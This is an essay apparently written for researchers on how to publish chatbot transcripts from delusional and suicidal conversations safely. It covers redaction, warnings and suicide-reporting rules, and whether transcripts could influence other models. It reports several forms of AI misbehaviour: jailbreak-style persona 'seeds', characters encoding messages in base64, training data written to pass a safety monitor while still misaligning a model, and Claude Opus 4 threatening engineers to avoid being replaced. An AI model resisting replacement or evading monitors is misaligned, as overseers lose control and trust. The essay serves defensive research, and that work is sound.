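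The harm in a chatbot's reply seldom lies in one word. If a chatbot tells a user, "Your sister would never understand this the way I do," there is no taboo word to mask. Writing "s*ster" would not reduce the harm, and hiding enough words to remove the emotional appeal would leave nothing to analyse. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar limit in a study of hateful emoji, where an asterisk would cover the entire symbol.

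Placeholders work well for details that readers do not need, such as a name or a street, but less well for manipulative text. "[RELATIVE] would never understand this the way I do" keeps the manipulative wording and turns it into a template that other people can fill in. A paraphrase is safer, such as "the chatbot claimed to understand the user better than his sister could."

Replacing letters with asterisks also fails to hide practical information. A reader who can guess the missing letters in a drug's name still learns the name, so researchers should remove it completely.

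### Labels and corrections

Kirk and colleagues suggest grey text by analogy with blurred and greyscale images, which other researchers have tried using to make content moderation less upsetting. They cite no test of grey text itself. Grey text is harder for people with poor eyesight to read, and the grey disappears when someone copies the words into a post, though a watermark survives in a screenshot.

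Corrections worked in the experiments that Ye and colleagues combined, but simple labels did not reliably help. A sentence explaining the error is therefore better than the word "false" in the margin.

The order of the sentences may matter too. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) advises journalists to lead with the facts and leave out myths where possible, because studies have found that people who read "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths. A researcher who studies false claims cannot leave them all out, but can state the correct fact before each one.

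Some delusional claims are difficult to correct. If a chatbot told a user that he could predict earthquakes, the authors can report that his predictions failed, but they have no measurement to cite if it told him that the universe had chosen him. They can still say that the chatbot had no evidence for the claim and point to similar claims it made to other users, if the logs contain them. If a chatbot claimed to be conscious, the safest correction is that a language model can produce such a claim whether or not it is true.

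### Rules for writing about suicide

Journalists have more developed rules for writing about suicide than researchers do. Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in the UK and Ireland, published its current *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* in June 2026. The core guidelines do not mention AI, and the charity covers chatbots in a separate *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*. WHO addresses its advice to everyone who speaks publicly about suicide, which would include researchers.

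Some evidence suggests that such rules work. WHO reports that after guidelines on reporting subway suicides came into use in Vienna, newspapers covered these deaths less sensationally, subway suicides fell by 75%, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. This is a before-and-after comparison in one city, so other changes may have contributed to the declines.

*Responsible Reporting of Suicide During COVID-19* (Knipe, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) adapted the rules for academic papers. It covers pandemic research, but its reasoning applies more widely. Journalists rely on titles, abstracts and press releases, so careless wording there can spread well beyond a journal's usual readers.

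| Rule for journalists | Whether it suits a research paper |
|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Yes, unless the paper is about methods |
| Do not blame a suicide on one cause | Yes, and a chat log could not establish one anyway |
| Avoid words such as "epidemic" | Yes, because a number is more accurate |
| Tell readers where to find help | Yes, in the notice and the press release |
| Keep "suicide" out of headlines | Mostly not, because other researchers must be able to find the paper |
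| Do not link to earlier stories about suicide | Not fully, because a paper has to cite its sources |
| Do not print suicide notes or last messages | Only in part, because these may be the evidence |

WHO allows one exception to its rule on methods. A journalist who decides to mention the method should do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. A paper on transcripts will rarely need to mention it at all. For titles, Knipe and colleagues ask authors only to remove the method, which seems the right compromise.

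Even when researchers leave a method out of the passages they publish, their reference list can reveal it, because some news headlines name the method and citations include headlines in full. They can instead cite a court filing or an article with a more careful headline if it supports the same fact.

The rule against publishing last messages conflicts most with exact reporting. WHO wants journalists to withhold suicide notes, final texts and last social media posts even when they are already public, because a news story reaches a different audience. Samaritans warns that such messages can lead vulnerable readers to identify with the person who died. The Illinois Department of Public Health's *Media Guidelines for Reporting on Suicide* recommends saying only that a note was found. But if a person dies during a conversation with a chatbot, the transcript may contain their last words, and how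 the chatbot answered them may be the most important finding of a study.

None of the three sets of guidelines covers a final message that a chatbot answered. One option is for researchers to describe the user's message in a few plain words and quote only the part of the chatbot's reply that shows the failure, provided that part names no method and does not present death as a solution. This keeps the evidence about the company's product and gives readers less of the person to identify with. But it loses the user's exact wording, which could matter if the company argues that the message was ambiguous.

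Samaritans' advice on inquests is that a coroner needs explicit detail to reach a verdict, but a wider audience usually does not. The same reasoning supports putting the full exchange, with its exact wording, under controlled access.

If the user survived, researchers can follow WHO's advice on interviews before they publish a page of quotations. People who volunteer their stories may not realise how wide publication could affect them, so a journalist should discuss this with them beforehand and, where possible, show them the text before it appears.

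### From raw excerpt to finished page

In this invented example, a user says that her kettle seems to boil faster when she sings. The chatbot replies: "Your voice is changing the water. No laboratory has noticed this, because no laboratory has listened the way you do. I feel privileged to witness it. Let's keep this between us until the pattern is complete."

The researchers want to show that the chatbot presented a casual remark as a discovery and discouraged the user from telling anyone. For this they need two phrases, "no laboratory has noticed this" and "keep this between us". They cut the sentence about feeling privileged because their claim is not about the chatbot's supposed feelings. They paraphrase the first sentence because anyone who read the original would be told that their own voice has power over water.

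Next they write the correction and put it first. For the source, they give the model, the month and the position of the message in the conversation, and describe the remark that prompted it. They leave out the exact date because it adds nothing to the argument and could help identify the user.

The passage goes in the middle of a paragraph in the results section:

> Singing does not make a kettle boil faster, because a voice carries less than a thousandth of the heating element's power. When a user said that her kettle seemed to respond to her singing, the chatbot agreed, claimed that "no laboratory has noticed this" and proposed to "keep this between us". The claim presents a lack of evidence as a sign of originality, and the proposal discourages the user from asking anyone who could test the idea. The reply is message 212 of 640 in a March 2026 conversation with Model A.

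The abstract mentions only that the chatbot endorsed a false belief and encouraged secrecy. An excerpt this mild needs no content warning. If the same section described the user's later thoughts of suicide, researchers should warn readers about this in a notice after the abstract, state there that the paper names no method, and include a helpline number.

Finally, the authors test the page on a colleague who has not seen the transcript. They show her the abstract alone, then a photograph of the quoted phrases cropped as tightly as possible, and ask what she thinks the authors believe. A crop of the finished paragraph is likely to include some of the correction or analysis, while a crop of the original reply would contain only the chatbot's words, addressed to the reader.

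### Faults a reviewer can spot

- The warning is beside or below the passage it concerns, so readers see the passage first. Nozza and Hovy found papers that put the disclaimer underneath the table of offensive examples.
- The warning says "sensitive content" and nothing more. A reader cannot use it to decide anything, and it may make them curious.
- The title or abstract contains a dramatic quotation. Databases display abstracts without the rest of the paper, so the quotation will circulate without its analysis.
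- A screenshot makes sense without its caption. The authors should put the label inside the image or, better, quote a few words in the text.
- The correction is in a footnote or on the next page, where someone who skims will miss it.
- Only colour or indentation separates the chatbot's words from the authors'. Both can vanish when someone copies the text, and screen-reading software may not announce them.
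- The authors removed a detail from the main text but left it in a reference, a file name or the supplementary data.
- The press release quotes more of the chatbot than the paper does. Reviewers seldom see press releases, so they would have to ask for it.

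## Keeping published transcripts from affecting other AI models

A published transcript can also affect language models in two ways. First, someone can paste it into a conversation with a chatbot, or a chatbot that searches the web can load the page itself, and the chatbot then continues from the text. This affects only that conversation and leaves the model unchanged. Second, a developer can collect the page along with the rest of the web and train a new model on it. Any one page is a tiny share of that data, but whatever the model learns reaches everyone who uses it.

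### Pasting a transcript into a chat

Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* documents two kinds of text that people shared in 2025 to bring about "awakened" characters. "Seeds" are persona prompts, usually a paragraph or two long. Most describe the character and include wording meant to loosen the chatbot's restrictions. "Spores" are stored descriptions of a particular character that let a user revive it in a new conversation or on another company's chatbot. People mostly kept spores for themselves, but some posted theirs widely.

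Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, which the people sharing seeds considered less responsive than GPT-4o, and about half produced a similar character. Other people had mixed results. The reader who tried the prompt from her case study on two versions of GPT-4o got a striking response from only one. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, who had come through what they called ChatGPT psychosis, reported reviving one character on chatbots from several companies, although models that reason at length before answering drifted back to normal.

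Nobody ran these trials systematically, and someone who hopes to meet a character will probably see one in an ambiguous reply. The trials show that pasting sometimes works, but not how often.

The same commenter had first moved the character from one chatbot to another by pasting in whole transcripts, and only later had a shorter version made. A long excerpt of the chatbot's messages may therefore have the same effect as a persona prompt, even if the researcher has deleted the prompt itself.

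It's unclear how much the wording matters. Another commenter gave two models text from a program that generates new-age nonsense, and both replied with more mysticism. Scrambled passages from two esoteric books had no such effect. A third commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion transmits very little information, because the other protein could already misfold. Similarly, a seed may only trigger something the model already tends to do. If so, withholding one seed protects people less than it seems to, since many other texts would work. But the exact wording would also have little scientific value, so researchers would lose little by leaving it out.

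### Texts written for later models

Lopez found that many of the manifestos these users posted were explicitly meant to get their ideas into the training data of the next generation of models. She recommended that AI companies remove all such material from their training data. She also wanted them to remove all discussion of consciousness, so that a later model's claims to be self-aware would be easier to interpret. She didn't expect this to end the phenomenon, because people can keep using seeds and spores with open models they run themselves.

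A text written to influence future models may not do so. One commenter pointed out that GPT-4o's talk of spirals increased sharply in April 2025, whereas Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with similar tendencies, was probably trained on nothing written after January. If so, Claude must have developed these themes without the manifestos. A second commenter thought the process had begun years earlier with Sydney, the erratic persona of a Microsoft chatbot, whose conversations people spread online. On this view, the source material is already all over the web, and if companies removed the writing about spirals, the behaviour would emerge in another form from what remained. The two commenters disagree about where the behaviour came from, but both accounts make Lopez's remedy look less effective.

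*Persona Parasitology* (2026) tries to derive testable predictions from the comparison with parasites. It argues that what spreads is a pattern of text and that the chatbot's character is only a symptom, so even a sincerely kind character could be part of a harmful pattern. In biology, a parasite that spreads through close contact needs its host to stay fairly healthy, while one that can survive outside the host does not. A text that spreads through training data needs its user only until it is posted online, so the post expects texts that spread this way to be able to do the most harm to users and still spread. It calls filtering the training data "an obvious move", but predicts that texts able to evade the filters would begin to appear within months.

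The post also lists reasons why the comparison might fail. Texts mix more freely than genes, chatbots can reason about strategy, and companies replace the models every few months and control the environment in which this happens. The post predicted that distinct strains would emerge within about a year, each suited to its own route. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection.

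Some commenters doubted the whole approach. One argued that nothing here evolves in Darwin's sense, because developers shape models through training and then copy them without errors. This partly misreads the post, which claims that the texts reproduce, not the models. Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. New cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone, although the seeds were presumably still online. This suggests the behaviour depended mostly on how OpenAI had trained one model, and much less on texts passing between models.

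### Experiments on training data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether writing about AI changes a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with the material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles, papers and stories, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

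The researchers then put the models in 4,174 scenarios and asked them to choose between two actions. The bad action usually helped the AI deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of these scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise.

| Training data | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
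|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect, and only in the situations they described. After the researchers gave all four models the same further training as assistants, the model trained on these documents made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. But documents added only towards the end of training had larger effects, and some of the increase in bad choices remained after the assistant training.

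Removing text about AI improved the models' behaviour more than adding bad examples worsened it. But the filter flagged over 9% of the main training data, including neutral discussion of AI, so we can't tell from this result which texts were harmful. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained each version only once, that their models are far less capable than the best ones, and that choosing between two written options is a crude measure of behaviour.

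The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens. At the average message length in DelusionEval, all 391,562 messages from the 19 users in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues would come to roughly 70 million tokens, about one eightieth as much. A single redacted log would be far smaller still, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to publish one. However, *Persona Parasitology* mentions that the amount of text needed to poison a model deliberately does not grow with the size of its training data. It is not yet known whether ordinary descriptions of AI behaviour work in the same way.

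In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic believes this behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil. In supporting experiments, described in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AI behaving well, and the models misbehaved significantly less in such tests. A larger training set, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

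Fairly small amounts of text can change a model if its developer trains it on them separately, after the main training. The experiments don't show that evil-AI stories caused the blackmail, because nobody trained a Claude model without those stories. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

None of these experiments used transcripts of delusional conversations, which might influence models more than stories do because of their form. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that traced the traits involved to documents in the original training data. The traits seemed more likely to carry over into behaviour when the documents had the form of an instruction and a response, or phrasing typical of a language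 model, and chatbot transcripts have both features.

However, training on documents doesn't always change a model deeply. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that such training failed to protect models against emergent misalignment that began with cheating on tasks. Tice and colleagues trained models on documents about well-behaved AI, and this also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

Developers can't rely on safety filters to catch every harmful text. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that passed a safety monitor and still misaligned a small research model. Claude did this mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. It had many attempts and could practise against the monitor, so the result is weak evidence of how often such data would arise by accident. But much of a delusional transcript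 reads like role-play, so a filter might well let it through.

One published transcript is very unlikely to change a future model noticeably. A large public collection in chat format is a more realistic concern, especially if a developer uses it late in training.

### Whether developers honour canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that lets developers find a document and filter it out of their training data. The idea comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, which are unreliable if a model has already seen the answers. In 2022 BIG-bench, a large collection of such tests, asked people to include a particular string in every file and in discussions of the tests. Other benchmarks adopted the practice, and many built the BIG-bench string into their own canary strings so that developers who filtered for the original would also filter out their files.

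*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives evidence that this has not worked reliably. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce the BIG-bench string. None of these models is current, but they come from three leading companies and span several years. Their ability to reproduce the string suggests that pages containing it were not filtered out of their training data. It doesn't prove that they were trained on the test questions, because a model could have learned the string from a page that merely discussed it.

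Google chooses not to filter on canary strings. Dave Orr, who has direct knowledge of how the company trains Gemini, said in the comments that it looks for the text of the benchmark questions instead. He considers this stronger because it also catches copies that lack the string, though he would do both if it were up to him. Anthropic's case is more puzzling. Its public statements often strongly imply that it filters on canary strings, yet Opus 4.5 had memorized this one.

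Orr's argument is reasonable for benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to transcripts, because developers have no list of delusional conversations to search for. Developers also have a stronger incentive to exclude benchmarks, because they use them to measure their own progress. Adding a canary string to a transcript is therefore best understood as asking developers to exclude it from training, with no guarantee that they will.

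### Comparing the precautions

| Precaution | Effect on pasting | Effect on training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the persona prompt | Prevents the easiest kind | Little, since the rest of the text remains | Others cannot repeat the conversation |
| Publishing the text as images | Makes it slower | Stops only developers who ignore text in images | Hard to search, and unusable with a screen reader |
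| Encrypting the file | Prevents it for anyone without the key | Prevents it until someone posts a readable copy | Impossible to search, and somebody has to manage the keys |
| Controlled access | Approved users could still do it, unless the agreement forbids it | Prevents it unless the file leaks | Most readers never see the text |
| Canary string | None | Prevents it only if the developer filters on the string | A filter may also remove the analysis |

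Publishing transcripts as images mainly inconveniences people, because current chatbots can read screenshots. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* had for years kept examples of such AI text in images and obscure places to avoid reinforcing the pattern. Another commenter complained that the images in Lopez's post interrupted the writing, and asked for quotations in plain text. Authors can add a written description to make an image accessible, but a full description puts the words back on the page for anyone to copy or collect.

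Encryption is more effective. Lopez encrypts the spores she collects. If a researcher prints the password beside the file, automated collection will probably fail, but any determined reader can still open it. If the researcher gives the password only to people they approve, this is a form of controlled access. Encoding the text is not enough. Lopez found two chatbot characters conversing in base64, a standard way of rewriting text as letters and digits, and they seemed to encode and decode it themselves, with some spelling mistakes.

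Researchers can also combine these methods. When Lopez mentioned that she had recorded 115 cases, a commenter proposed that researchers share a dataset privately and include canary strings in case it leaked. This combination suits long transcripts because private sharing doesn't depend on the developers' cooperation and adding the string takes almost no effort.

It seems better to put the canary string in the file of long excerpts and leave it out of the paper itself. If a developer filters out documents that contain the string, the filter will remove the whole paper, including the explanation of what the chatbot did wrong. People will ask future chatbots about AI delusions, and a model trained without any research on them may give worse answers. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI did. Many of those examples described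 an AI that considered the bad action and rejected it. A paper that briefly quotes a harmful reply and then explains what a better one would have been is at least somewhat similar.
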